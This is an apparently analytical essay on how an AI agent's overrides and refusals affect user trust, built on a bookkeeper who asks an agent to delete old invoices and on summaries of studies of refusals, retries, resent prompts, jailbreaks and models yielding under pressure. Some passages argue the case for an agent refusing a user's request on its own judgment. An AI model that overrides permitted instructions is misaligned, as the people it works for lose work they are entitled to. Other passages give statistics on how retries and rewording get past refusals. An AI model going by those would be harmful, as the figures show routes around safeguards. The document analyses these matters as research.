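Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that works like a tally of good and bad experiences. Each time the machine succeeds, the user adds a fixed amount to the good side, α. Each time it fails, the user adds another fixed amount, often a larger one, to the bad side, β. Trust is the good side's share of the total:

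trust = α/(α + β).

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. As the totals grow, the distribution narrows and each new experience changes trust less.

Suppose the bookkeeper has given the agent ten jobs. Eight went well and two went badly, so trust is 8/10, or 0.80. The agent then refuses to delete the folder of old invoices. The bookkeeper decides that the invoices were useless and counts this mistaken override as three bad experiences. The bad count rises from 2 to 5, and trust falls to 8/13, or about 0.62. To bring trust back to 0.80, the good count must reach 20, four times the bad count, so the agent needs twelve more good experiences with no bad ones in between.

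If the bookkeeper delegates only when trust is above 0.70, delegation stops, and the bookkeeper gets no new evidence that could restore trust. Four good jobs would bring trust back to 12/17, or 0.71, but the agent may never get them, even though it may be just as useful as it was the day before. In the earlier example, the bookkeeper's future requests were worth 1.9 units in total, so losing them is worse than losing the 1 unit of benefit from deleting the folder.

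The same refusal lowers trust much less if it comes later. If the bookkeeper had already given the agent a hundred jobs and eighty had gone well, trust would fall only to 80/103, or 0.78, and the bookkeeper would keep delegating.

Users may also judge an agent's record separately for each kind of work. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confidently wrong answers lowered trust over many later interactions, and when the errors were all on one type of question, people lost trust in the system's answers to that type. If five of the bookkeeper's ten jobs were deletions and four of those went well, the refusal lowers trust in the agent's deletions from 4/5 (0.80) to 4/8 (0.50). The bookkeeper might then stop asking for deletions but still let the agent send out invoices.

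Over many jobs, trust in this model settles at a level that depends on how reliable the agent is and how heavily failures count. If a share q of jobs go well and each failure counts three times as much as a success, trust approaches q/(q + 3(1 − q)). An agent that does well 80% of the time ends up at 0.57, and one that does well 90% of the time at 0.75. To stay above 0.70, the agent has to do well more than 87.5% of the time.

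A user who has stopped delegating to the agent can regain trust in it by trying it again on a low-stakes job, or by hearing from a colleague that it has been working well. The model includes neither possibility, because it updates the user's trust only from jobs the user delegates.

### How much more a failure counts

The factor of three is only an illustration. The table shows how the bookkeeper's trust of 0.80 changes if the mistaken override counts for less.

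| Weight of the mistaken override | Trust afterwards | Good jobs needed to get back above 0.70 | Good jobs needed to get back to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | None | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.696 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 4 | 12 |

When trust is high, a failure changes it more than a success, even if the two have equal weight, because trust has more room to fall than to rise. Starting from 0.80, a success raises trust by about 0.02 and a failure lowers it by about 0.07. An experiment in which failures change trust three times as much as successes therefore doesn't show that people give failures three times the weight.

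Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured these changes in trust directly. They showed 75 people pictures and then tested their memory in 40 rounds. In each round, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

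A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. In otherwise matching situations, failures moved trust about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as successes. But trust at the end averaged about 71 across the three groups, and at that level, a tally that weighted failures and successes equally would move trust about 2.4 times as much after a failure as after a success. By this rough calculation, people gave failures only 1.1 to 1.3 times the weight of successes.

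Trust also depended on how participants did without the aid. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when they had first chosen the wrong picture and then switched to the right one, but by only 1.2 points when their first choice was already right. A justified override should therefore earn the most trust from a user who knows that the request was a mistake. A wrong recommendation lowered trust less when the participant's final answer was still right.

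Guo and Yang fitted their tally model to trust ratings from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 rounds and rated their trust after each one. For most people, failures weighed more than successes. The model's typical error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two earlier models. It did not fit everyone well. Some people's trust swung widely, and four reported almost no trust throughout. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also sorted people into three types by how their trust changed. An average weight for failures therefore predicts some users' trust poorly.

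In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), each failure by a robot lowered trust 1.5 times as much as each success raised it, a ratio the paper cites from a meta-analysis. When the robot succeeded 90% of the time, total losses of trust were only 13% of total gains. Trust can therefore grow even if each failure affects it more than each success, as long as failures are rare.

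How much a failure affects trust may also depend on how much users learn about the AI from it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were correct over 50 rounds, using only the confidence it reported. One group had an overconfident AI and another had an underconfident one. People learned at different rates from correct and wrong answers, and they adjusted most after the surprises that were most informative about the AI.

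An agent that refuses too often resembles an underconfident AI, which people in this experiment learned to judge well. Their share of correct judgements rose from 62% in the first ten rounds to 88% in the last ten. A bookkeeper might likewise learn that the agent objects too often when old files are involved, and give its objections less weight. But the people in the experiment found out after every round whether the AI had been right.

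Lower trust also changes what people do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants completed four trials in which an assistant argued for an answer and they received feedback. A helpful assistant persuaded 80% of them in the first trial and 95% in the last, while the share persuaded by one that was sometimes wrong fell from 77% to 54%. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot carried out construction-style tasks such as deliveries. Trust rose quickly after a success and dropped sharply after a failure, and after as few as two errors people became less willing to give the robot more work.

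### Harm that nobody sees

The tally works only if the user can tell a good experience from a bad one. Guo and Yang list this as a limitation, since their model needs every task to end in a clear success or failure that the user sees at once. Overrides seldom end that way. If the agent refuses to delete invoices that the tax office will later ask for, the bookkeeper sees a full folder and an unfinished job, and would see the same if the override were a mistake. The tax office may not write for another year, and by then the bookkeeper may have forgotten that the agent objected.

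A justified override therefore lowers trust as much as a mistaken one, to 0.62, if the bookkeeper assumes that the agent was wrong. If the tax office does write and the bookkeeper remembers the refusal, the bookkeeper can remove the three bad experiences from the tally and add a good one, which raises trust to 9/11, or 0.82. The letter arrives whether or not the bookkeeper still uses the agent, so it can restart delegation even after the bookkeeper has stopped giving the agent work.

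The user could also find out whether the agent was right by ignoring it. If the bookkeeper deletes the folder by hand and nobody ever asks for the invoices, the agent looks overcautious. If the tax office does ask, the agent was plainly right, but the invoices are gone. The clearest proof of an agent's good judgement therefore comes from overrides that failed to prevent the harm, because when an override works, the user has little reason to think the harm would ever have happened.

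Experiments with visible outcomes show that users' trust depends on what they know. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), trust generally grew as people saw results showing that the AI was accurate, and dropped after relying on it made their answer worse. But catching a mistake may not be enough to earn trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an AI caught a human advisor's errors. Whether and how it stepped in had no significant main effect on people's trust, which depended much more on whether they had seen the advisor make a mistake.

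Even a user who sees every outcome may lose trust in an agent that is making good decisions. Suppose the agent overrides five requests like the bookkeeper's, each with a 20% chance of harm, and the bookkeeper later learns which ones would have caused harm. On average, one override was justified and four were mistaken. If each mistaken override counts three times, the bookkeeper adds 1 to the good count and 12 to the bad count, and trust falls from 8/10 (0.80) to 9/23 (0.39).

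But the justified override prevented 9 units of harm, while the four mistaken ones lost only 4 units of benefit. A user who tallied those units would add 9 to the good side and 4 to the bad side. Trust would be 17/23, or 0.74, and the user would keep delegating.

### When a robot disobeys

Mirsky suggests that people may see an agent that disobeys to prevent harm as more expert than one that always complies. This is most likely when the danger is obvious, as it was in *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025). Kuzmenko and Shvai gave 54 people ten short written scenarios in which someone asks a robot to do something risky, such as carrying a crate stacked above its rated capacity. In each scenario the robot either complied, refused out of concern that someone might get hurt, or refused and offered a safer alternative. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 when the robot complied,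 6.11 when it refused out of concern, and 6.20 when it refused and offered an alternative.

Participants only read about the robots, and most were between 18 and 24 and lived in Ukraine. No scenario involved a mistaken refusal. Kuzmenko and Shvai used the ratings to build a simulated user for training software agents. Their trust formula penalizes harm but not refusals of safe commands. One trained agent refused about 19 times per episode and kept average trust at 0.98 out of 1, although 22% of its refusals were unjustified. This result shows what the formula rewards, but it is little evidence of how people would react to so many refusals.

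People react differently when they can't see the reason for a refusal. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. Some fires needed both of them. Halfway through, the player called the robot to a shared task and it declined because it was helping someone else leave the building, out of the player's sight. Half the players received only the message "I'm busy," while the others read that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. After 30 seconds the robot came back and helped as usual for the rest of the game.

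Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game. Among those who received no explanation, average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 and recovered to 6.21 by the end. Among those who received one, it fell from 7.95 to 4.74 and recovered to 7.89. The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop, but with it trust recovered almost fully. On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, scores fell by about the same amount in both groups, 6.35 points without an explanation and 5.79 with one. The evidence that the explanation helped therefore comes mainly from the ratings during play.

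These drops are far larger than those Yang and colleagues found after a wrong recommendation. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, trust fell from 0.79 to 0.36 in the group that received no explanation. In the tally model, one bad experience can cause such a fall only if it weighs about 1.2 times as much as all earlier experience combined. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a factor of three may be too small a weight for a teammate's refusal to help in a fire.

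The other group's recovery doesn't fit a simple tally either. To get back to 7.89 through good experiences alone, players would have needed about 3.6 times as many after the refusal as before it, but the two halves of the game were about equally long. More likely, players came to see the refusal differently and gave it less weight, as the bookkeeper might after a letter from the tax office. Players with an explanation also rated the robot's integrity higher after the game than before it, while those without one rated it lower.

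Players in the game needed the robot for some of the fires, so they kept working with it even when they trusted it least, and it could regain their trust by helping. Users who are free to stop delegating may never see an agent's later good work.

Trust in a machine's ability and trust in its intentions can also change separately. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, Jelínek and Fischer (2023) had volunteers play a guessing game with a small humanoid robot for a chocolate. Partway through, the robot became mean or began to play against its partner. Moral trust, meaning trust in qualities such as honesty and goodwill, fell sharply, while the change in trust in its performance could have been due to chance. Trust rose again after the robot apologised and behaved well. The result is at most weak evidence about overrides, because technical problems left only 14 people in the analysis and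 the robot wasn't protecting anyone. If it does apply to overrides, a bookkeeper might still think the agent is good at sorting files but doubt its intentions.

### Repeated refusals from a chatbot

The largest of these studies, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), looked at refusals that had nothing to do with danger. Each of the 599 participants, all adults in the United States, saw an AI system's responses to 18 questions about everyday facts, such as whether cracking your knuckles is harmful. Some answers were true and some were hallucinations, which are plausible but false. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals, and two groups saw four. At each frequency, one group was told only that the system was unable to answer, and the other was also told that the system had found too little or conflicting information.

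Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. In every group that saw refusals, they were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. They rated false answers as less accurate than true ones (about 3.1 versus 3.9) but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals.

Explaining refusals helped only when they were rare. With two refusals, an explanation raised users' satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, satisfaction was 1.24 without an explanation and 1.41 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Even rare, explained refusals slightly lowered average satisfaction across all 18 responses, from 3.38 to 3.21.

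Nahar and colleagues also tested whether refusals make a system's other answers more believable. A person who admits to not knowing some things may seem more reliable about the rest. Participants rated true answers 3.98 for accuracy when the system never refused and between 3.86 and 3.92 when it sometimes did, and none of the differences was significant. They also didn't think the refusing systems were more confident in their answers.

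The design gave participants no reason to think that the systems that refused gave more accurate answers. Refusals replaced true and false answers equally, so half of the answers were true in every group: nine of 18 without refusals, eight of 16 with two and seven of 14 with four. Users might give more credit to a system whose refusals made its remaining answers more accurate, especially if they could check those answers, but this experiment could not show whether they would.

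After the last question, participants rated the system as a whole on 13 measures, including how competent, trustworthy and useful it was and whether they intended to use it in future. Although people clearly disliked the refusals, the refusals made no significant difference to these ratings. The system that never refused scored 0.09 points higher on a five-point scale than the average of the others (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). Neither the number of refusals (two or four) nor whether they came with an explanation made a significant difference.

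Participants' ratings of the refusing systems varied with their need for closure, meaning how strongly they prefer definite answers to uncertainty, which a questionnaire measured before the task. Those one standard deviation above average rated the refusing systems 0.41 points lower than the one that always answered. Those one standard deviation below average rated the refusing systems 0.24 points higher, though that difference could be due to chance. People with a high need for closure were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones, so the users most put off by a cautious system may be among those who most need one.

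These results are evidence against treating every refusal as a serious failure, but they may not apply to overrides like the bookkeeper's. The system refused only because it lacked knowledge, never because it judged a request harmful. Participants did not choose the questions or need the answers. The responses were written in advance, so participants could not rephrase a question. They also could not end the conversation when they lost patience, as real users do. Half of the participants finished in under 17 minutes. Because the order was random, Nahar and colleagues could not test whether a refusal changed how people judged the next answer.

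### Trust over weeks and months

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most studies of people making decisions with AI cover a single session. One exception it describes is a field study by Kahr and colleagues, in which logistics experts came to trust an AI system more over time even though they recognised its flaws.

Users' trust can fall after an initial rise. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot first in a lecture and then in a longer project. After the lecture, 49% trusted it more than before and 17% trusted it less. Among those whose trust had risen, 49% trusted it even more after the project, but 40% trusted it less. First impressions were a poor predictor of later trust, which matters for an agent that first overrides its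 user early on.

Users' trust can also rise in one respect while falling in another. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports three waves of surveys in which people came to see AI as more reliable, while their ratings of how safely it handled data fell from 5.5 in the second wave to 4.9 in the third. A single trust score would not show such a split, nor would it show that a bookkeeper still thinks an agent does excellent work but no longer expects it to follow instructions. These longer studies dealt with the quality of AI's help and did not measure how trust changes after an override.

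## Asking again and rewording the request

If the agent refuses to delete the folder of invoices, the bookkeeper can repeat the request, reword it, or add that the accountant has copies. Each is a retry, a second attempt at a refused request.

A retry can succeed because the user gives the agent new information. If the accountant really has copies, deleting the folder is harmless, and the retry reverses a mistaken override within a minute. Such retries make overrides less of a burden for users whose requests were harmless. A retry can also succeed because of a lapse, in which the agent deletes the folder on the second attempt although it has learned nothing new. Lapses make overrides less useful, because the override then only delays the harm.

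### When a retry should change the agent's estimate

The agent put the chance that the deletion would be harmful at p = 20%, and with the stakes used so far it should override when p is above 10%. The bookkeeper now writes that the accountant has copies. How far p should fall depends on how much more often the agent would read that sentence when the deletion is harmless than when it is harmful.

Suppose bookkeepers whose deletions are harmless write it 60% of the time. Those whose deletions are harmful write it 20% of the time, some because they are mistaken about the copies and some because they want the job done. Bayes' rule then gives

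p = (0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.04/0.52 ≈ 0.08.

This is below the threshold, so the agent should delete the folder. If the sentence appeared in 40% of the harmful cases instead, p would fall only to about 0.14, and the agent should keep refusing. The explanation changes the decision only if it is at least 2.25 times as common in harmless cases as in harmful ones.

A user who is adding real information and one who is retrying until the agent slips can send the same sentence, so the agent often cannot tell them apart. It can only estimate how common each is, and that estimate can go out of date. Once bookkeepers notice that mentioning the accountant gets folders deleted, more of those in a hurry will mention the accountant. If the share of harmful cases that mention the accountant rises from 20% in January to 40% in June, deleting the folders will no longer be the right decision.

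Explanations that the agent can check do not lose their effect in this way. If the bookkeeper writes that the copies are on a shared drive, the agent can look. Finding them there might lower p to 1%, whatever the bookkeeper's motive for mentioning them.

A reworded request should also change the agent's decision when the user is asking for something different. "Delete the invoices that are more than ten years old" has a lower p than the original order, and "move the folder to the archive" has a lower H, because someone can move it back.

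If the new words add no fact and leave the task unchanged, p should stay close to 20%. Repetition is weak evidence. A bookkeeper who read the agent's reason, checked the folder again and repeated the order probably has grounds for doing so, but one who checked nothing can send the same message. An agent should be especially careful not to count one explanation several times. If it treated five mentions of the accountant as five separate pieces of evidence, each as strong as the first, p would drop from 20% to about 0.1%.

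### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose that on each attempt the agent carries out a request it ought to refuse with probability q, independently of what it did before. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k.

With q = 0.1 and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, so an agent that refuses nine times out of ten gives in to 41% of users who ask five times. The table shows how quickly small lapse rates add up over repeated attempts.

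| Chance of a lapse per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

The user needs only one success, and refusing a later request doesn't undo a deletion. In the earlier example, overriding a hundred requests like the bookkeeper's prevented 180 units of harm and gave up 80 units of benefit, a net gain of 100. If every bookkeeper made five more attempts, each with probability q = 0.1 of success, the agent would delete 41% of the folders anyway. The overrides would then prevent about 106 units of harm and give up about 47 units of benefit. The net gain would fall to about 59, before counting anyone's time.

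### Why real attempts are not independent

Two agents with the same average lapse rate of 10% can respond very differently to repeated requests. One might have a 10% chance of giving in on each attempt, whatever the request. Another might always carry out a tenth of requests and never the rest. At least one of five attempts succeeds 41% of the time with the first agent but only 10% of the time with the second, because repeating a request that it never carries out doesn't help.

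Language models are closer to the second agent. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven openly available models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model ought to refuse. When a model's most likely reply to a prompt was a refusal, they drew ten more replies at random. At an ordinary randomness setting, at least one of the ten was not a refusal for between 3% and 17% of these prompts, depending on the model.

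In Howard and colleagues' data, about 1.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's individual replies were not clear refusals. If attempts were independent, the formula would give at least one such reply in ten attempts for about 12% of the prompts, but they found one for only about 3%. Garbled replies may explain part of the gap, because they count in the 1.3% but not in the 3%. The rest is consistent with the model refusing most of these prompts every time and a few only some of the time.

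Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found the same pattern in four small models that answered each harmful request twenty times. The models made the same decision every time on most requests and varied mainly on borderline ones. Repeating a request is therefore most likely to work when the agent's decision was close. If a borderline request is one with p near the override threshold, obeying it loses little on average, so these lapses do less damage than the same number spread over all requests. The bookkeeper's request is further from the threshold, with twice the probability needed for an override.

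Memory also makes attempts depend on each other. An agent that can still see its earlier refusal may repeat it for consistency, so the formula overstates how often sending the same text again succeeds. The user can also use the reason the agent gave to write a better second request, so the formula may understate the success of someone who learns from each refusal.

### What keeps a user trying

Suppose a user values the result at 10, each attempt takes effort worth 0.5, and q is the chance that an attempt succeeds. One more attempt is worth 10q − 0.5 on average, so the user should keep trying as long as they believe q is above 0.05. The bookkeeper values the deletion at only 1, so the same effort would be worthwhile only if q were above 0.5. But retyping a sentence takes far less effort than writing a new explanation. If that effort is worth 0.02 per attempt, the bookkeeper should retry when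 q is above 0.02.

Users don't know q, but they can estimate it by keeping a tally of lapses and refusals, the same kind of tally Guo and Yang used for trust. Suppose a user who values the result at 10 starts with an estimate of 0.20, as if they had seen one lapse in five attempts. After n refusals the estimate is 1/(5 + n), which reaches 0.05 when n is 15. An agent that never lapses therefore has to refuse this user fifteen times, and the user puts in 7.5 units of effort and gains nothing. But the next time the agent refuses something similar, the user has no reason to try again.

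If the agent lapses on the third attempt, the tally becomes two lapses in eight attempts and the estimate rises to 0.25. It would then take 32 refusals in a row to bring the estimate down to 0.05. This single lapse more than doubles the number of attempts the user will make next time, so part of the damage from a lapse occurs in later requests.

A retry that gives the agent new information has the same effect if the user doesn't know why it worked. If the agent deletes the folder after the bookkeeper mentions the accountant's copies but gives no reason, the bookkeeper may conclude that asking twice is enough. If the agent says which fact changed its decision, or which fact would change it, the user has a better option than retrying blindly.

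### Resending refused story prompts

The best evidence on what users actually do comes from people writing fiction. WildChat is a public collection of conversations between several OpenAI models and users who let researchers publish their chats in return for free access. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) identified 275,635 requests for stories in WildChat and linked versions of the same prompt, even across conversations. The models refused about 23% of the sexually explicit or similarly crude requests and 1.9% of the others.

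Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that followed a refusal were resends, compared with 8% of those that followed other replies. A prompt counted as a resend if the user sent the same text again within two hours. People also resend a prompt to get another version of a story they liked, so roughly half of the resends after a refusal might have happened anyway.

For the average user, about 36% of resends were not refused. Combined with the 17%, this means very roughly 6% of the prompts that followed a refusal were identical resends that worked. The 36% is far above what Howard and colleagues found even with ten attempts, but the two figures come from different models and requests. People may also resend mainly the prompts they expect to get through, such as requests for fiction that a model refuses only some of the time.

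Resending a request worked much more often when the model had no memory of refusing it. Among users who retried in both situations, resends escaped refusal 28% of the time without that memory and 7% of the time with it. Memory therefore makes it harder to get past a refusal by repeating a request. This also affects users whose harmless requests were refused by mistake, and new information helps them more than another attempt.

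Deshmukh and colleagues also looked for jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safety rules. In 83.1% of the groups of related prompts that contained a jailbreak prompt, the first one came at the start, before any refusal. Most of these users had apparently decided to use a jailbreak before the model could refuse that story. They may have learned from refusals of other stories, but the figure is evidence that refusals don't usually turn ordinary users into adversaries partway through a request.

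Refusals also do not explain why some users revise the same prompt for so long. Groups of related prompts were 1.78 times as large for explicit stories as for the same users' other stories, and still 1.54 times as large without the groups that contained a refusal. People kept going mostly because they wanted more of the story.

These logs are limited evidence about overrides. Deshmukh and colleagues counted a resend only if the text was identical, so the 17% excludes everyone who reworded the request. The figure also doesn't show what happened to users who did not try again, though *RAW* (2026) offers a way to measure how often a refusal makes people disengage. An explicit story is also a different kind of risk from a lost invoice, because the user generally knows exactly what the request will produce, so the agent has no hidden facts to discover.

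### When users explain what they want

A request can look harmful even when its purpose is harmless. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 398 such requests. In one, a person asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, and turns out to be taking a marketing course. For each request, they wrote a checklist of harmless information that would serve the real purpose, with 18 items on average. A language model then played the user in 5,970 conversations, averaging four replies each, with 14 other models.

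The models' first replies covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the checklist. When the request included its purpose from the start, they covered about 25% to 72%, so the models had left out information that they could give. Over a whole conversation, the replies together covered 37% to 75% if the user explained the purpose at some point and 15% to 50% if the user never did.

Replies covered 16.4 percentage points more of the checklist than the same model's average when the user had plainly explained the purpose, and 7.1 points less when the user had only objected or reworded the request. This shows that the models responded more to information than to insistence, as an agent that updates p properly should. Objecting did not necessarily leave users worse off than saying nothing, because the average includes all the replies that followed explanations.

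Explanations also made the models less cautious. A separate model rated each reply for harmful content from 1 to 5, and Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as a violation if any reply scored at least 4. In conversations with explanations, every model had a higher violation rate by the end than after the first reply. The rate rose least for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 7.9% to 12.2%, and most for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 9.4% to 65.0%.

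Part of any such increase comes from repetition alone, because a conversation with four replies has four chances to contain a bad one. Conversations in which the user gives no explanation help separate this effect from that of the explanations. The average score of Qwen3-Next-80B's worst reply was 1.5 after one reply, 3.3 after a conversation with no explanation, and 3.9 after a conversation with one, so three quarters of the increase occurred without any new information from the user. For a related model, Qwen3-235B, the scores were 1.5, 2.3 and 3.6, so most of the increase came with the explanations.

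In this benchmark, the agent often yielded to the user, so a firm refusal at the start was a poor predictor of how the conversation would end. With explanations, conversations reached an average harm score between 3.0 and 3.3 whether the agent's first reply was helpful or unhelpful. Users who were refused at first also recovered most of what they had missed.

In most cases it should have, because every purpose in the benchmark was harmless by design. Zheng and colleagues did not include people who give a false purpose, so a model that believed everyone would do well on their measure of usefulness. The harm scores show why that would be risky. A harmful passage is the same text whether a marketing student or a fraudster reads it, and an explanation that persuades the model to write it for the student may also work for the fraudster.

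### Pressure without new information

In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested the reverse case, in which the user insists and the model should not give in. Parikh wrote nine scenes of four user messages each and sent the same messages to 60 models from 13 companies, regardless of how the models replied. In one scene, the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54. In another, the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take, and later says their job depends on it. In others, the user wants encouragement for a bad plan, such as leaving nursing school one semester early to run an online shop.

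A model "folded" if any of its replies gave up the position that Parikh had set in advance. Models folded in 22% of the runs on the first three scenes and in 34% of the runs on six scenes Parikh added later. Newer models folded less, and so did models that scored higher on an index of general capability. The correlation between fold rate and capability score was −0.64 on the first set and −0.69 on the second. Because newer models are also more capable, we cannot tell from these data which of the two matters.

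When these models produced an improper document, they mostly did so at the first request and rarely after declining. In the doctor's note scene, 94% of the folds came in the first reply, before the user had applied any pressure. In a scene about writing fake customer reviews, the share was 79%. Insisting worked better when the user wanted approval. All the folds in a scene about quitting work to trade shares came in the third or fourth reply, as did most of those in the nursing school scene.

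Many of the late folds were mild. In about 87% of those in the share trading and nursing school scenes, the model withdrew a warning without endorsing the plan. It would typically warn twice, then apologise for dwelling on the risks once the user asked it to be happy for them. Parikh counts this as giving up the position but notes that a reasonable person might do the same. For an agent that can act, apologising is very different from changing what it does. If it apologises to the bookkeeper for being fussy but leaves the folder where it is, the override is still in place.

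Each model went through each scene twice, and at least 90% of the time it gave in on both runs or on neither. This is further evidence that the result of a second attempt is not independent of the first. It also means that if a model gives in to a request once, the user can usually count on the same request working on that model again.

Parikh kept the scenes on which models differed and dropped those on which every model held, so the fold rates do not show how often models fold in ordinary use. A model that never changed its answer for any reason would score perfectly on Parikh's scenes but poorly on Zheng and colleagues' test. The bookkeeper needs an agent that gives way when shown the accountant's copies but not when given a fourth demand in capital letters, and neither study tests both in one conversation.

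### When the user keeps declining the agent's advice

An agent's position can also weaken when the user declines its recommendation. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in which a user disclosed suicidal thoughts. Every chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line or a trusted person, and 99.7% of the conversations included this recommendation in the first reply. The scripted user kept declining until the chatbot stopped recommending help or the user had declined ten times.

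Nepal and colleagues measured persistence as the number of times the user could decline before the chatbot stopped recommending outside help. The average ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, nearly the full possible range. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the user's first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot was still recommending help after the user had declined ten times.

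The seriousness of the situation affected persistence less than the choice of chatbot did. Chatbots persisted through an average of 1.26 more declined referrals when users said they intended to act than when users expressed only a passive wish to be dead. Under the override rule, a much larger H should justify much more insistence.

Persistence here measures how long a chatbot repeats its advice, which is not quite the same as how long it holds its view. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never repeated the referral right after the user declined it, but it asked about the user's safety in every reply at that stage. Once the user had changed the subject, it recommended outside help again in 76% of conversations. At the same stage as the first set of replies, right after the user declined, Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral nearly every time but asked about safety in only 2% of replies. The bookkeeper's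 agent might mention the tax office once, drop the subject, and still estimate the risk at 20%.

This distinction may explain why newer models seem to be getting firmer in one study and less firm in the other. Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of successive versions, and the newer model persisted less in every pair. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half. Parikh found that newer models generally hold their position better. The OpenAI models released in 2026 did so in most of Parikh's scenes, but in the nursing school scene all of them gave in. In both studies, then, the newest OpenAI models were more likely to drop a warning.

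Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be. Their user followed a script, so they could not see whether repeating the advice leads people to seek help or drives them away. They did find that the chatbots rarely tried to learn why the user had declined. The chatbots asked what stood in the way in only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help. Asking can resolve a disagreement that repetition cannot, since the answer may give either side a reason to change its mind. The bookkeeper's agent could ask why the bookkeeper is sure that nobody will need the invoices, and might learn about the accountant's copies before the second attempt instead of after the fifth.

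## Leaving, and taking the request to another model

A bookkeeper who is tired of arguing with the agent can stop using it, and the agent then loses the bookkeeper's future requests. The bookkeeper may also get rid of the folder of invoices anyway, by deleting it by hand or getting another model to do it. Either can happen without the other. The bookkeeper might delete the folder by hand and keep the agent for everything else, or cancel the subscription and never get round to deleting the folder.

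### What a departure costs

In the earlier example, the agent was worth 0.1 units to the bookkeeper on each ordinary request, and future requests were worth 1.9 in total. The bookkeeper loses all of that by leaving only if nothing can replace the agent. If another model would be worth 0.08 per request, the bookkeeper loses 0.02 per request, or 0.02 × 19 = 0.38 in total. Users lose less by leaving when they have a good outside option, so they probably leave more often.

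If the bookkeeper switches to another model, the company that sells the agent loses all its income from the bookkeeper, however good the replacement is. The company therefore has a stronger reason than the user to avoid overrides that drive people away. Similarly, the agent in *The Confidence Game* had a reason to overstate its confidence so that it could keep earning its fee.

With the stakes in this example, a small rise in departures doesn't change the right decision. Overriding the deletion was worth 1 unit more on average than obeying. If an override raises the chance that the bookkeeper leaves for good by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.19 units without a replacement and about 0.04 with one. The chance would have to rise by more than 50 points to cancel the gain. For a request close to the override threshold, where overriding gains very little, a rise of a few points could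 cancel it.

### A natural experiment in chat logs

A company could measure how many users a refusal drives away by refusing some of them at random, but it would have to fulfil some risky requests on purpose, and outsiders can't run such a test on another company's model. In *RAW*, Kireyev used a natural experiment instead. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 began with the same request for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, and the model refused nine times and answered once. Since chance decided which conversation got the answer, a difference in what users did next is evidence of the refusal's effect.

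Most prompts do not recur word for word. Kireyev therefore represented each prompt as a list of 1,024 numbers, chosen so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists, and added a risk score from an automatic moderation tool. From these, statistical models predicted how likely a refusal was and how likely the user was to continue in either case. The main estimate combines the predictions so that, with enough data, it comes out right if either the refusal model or the continuation model is right. It measures

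E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1].

T is 1 if the model's first reply was a refusal. Y(1) is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal, and Y(0) is 1 if the user would send another message after an answer. The formula therefore gives the effect of refusals on whether users sent another message, in the conversations where the first reply was a refusal.

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models, using WildChat and a second public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a website where people try out different models. The analysis covered only prompts with at least a slight sign of risk. Some models appeared in more than one set of conversations, so there were 19 combinations of model and conversation set, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal clearly made users less likely to continue. The percentages in the table follow from Kireyev's analysis of labelling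 errors.

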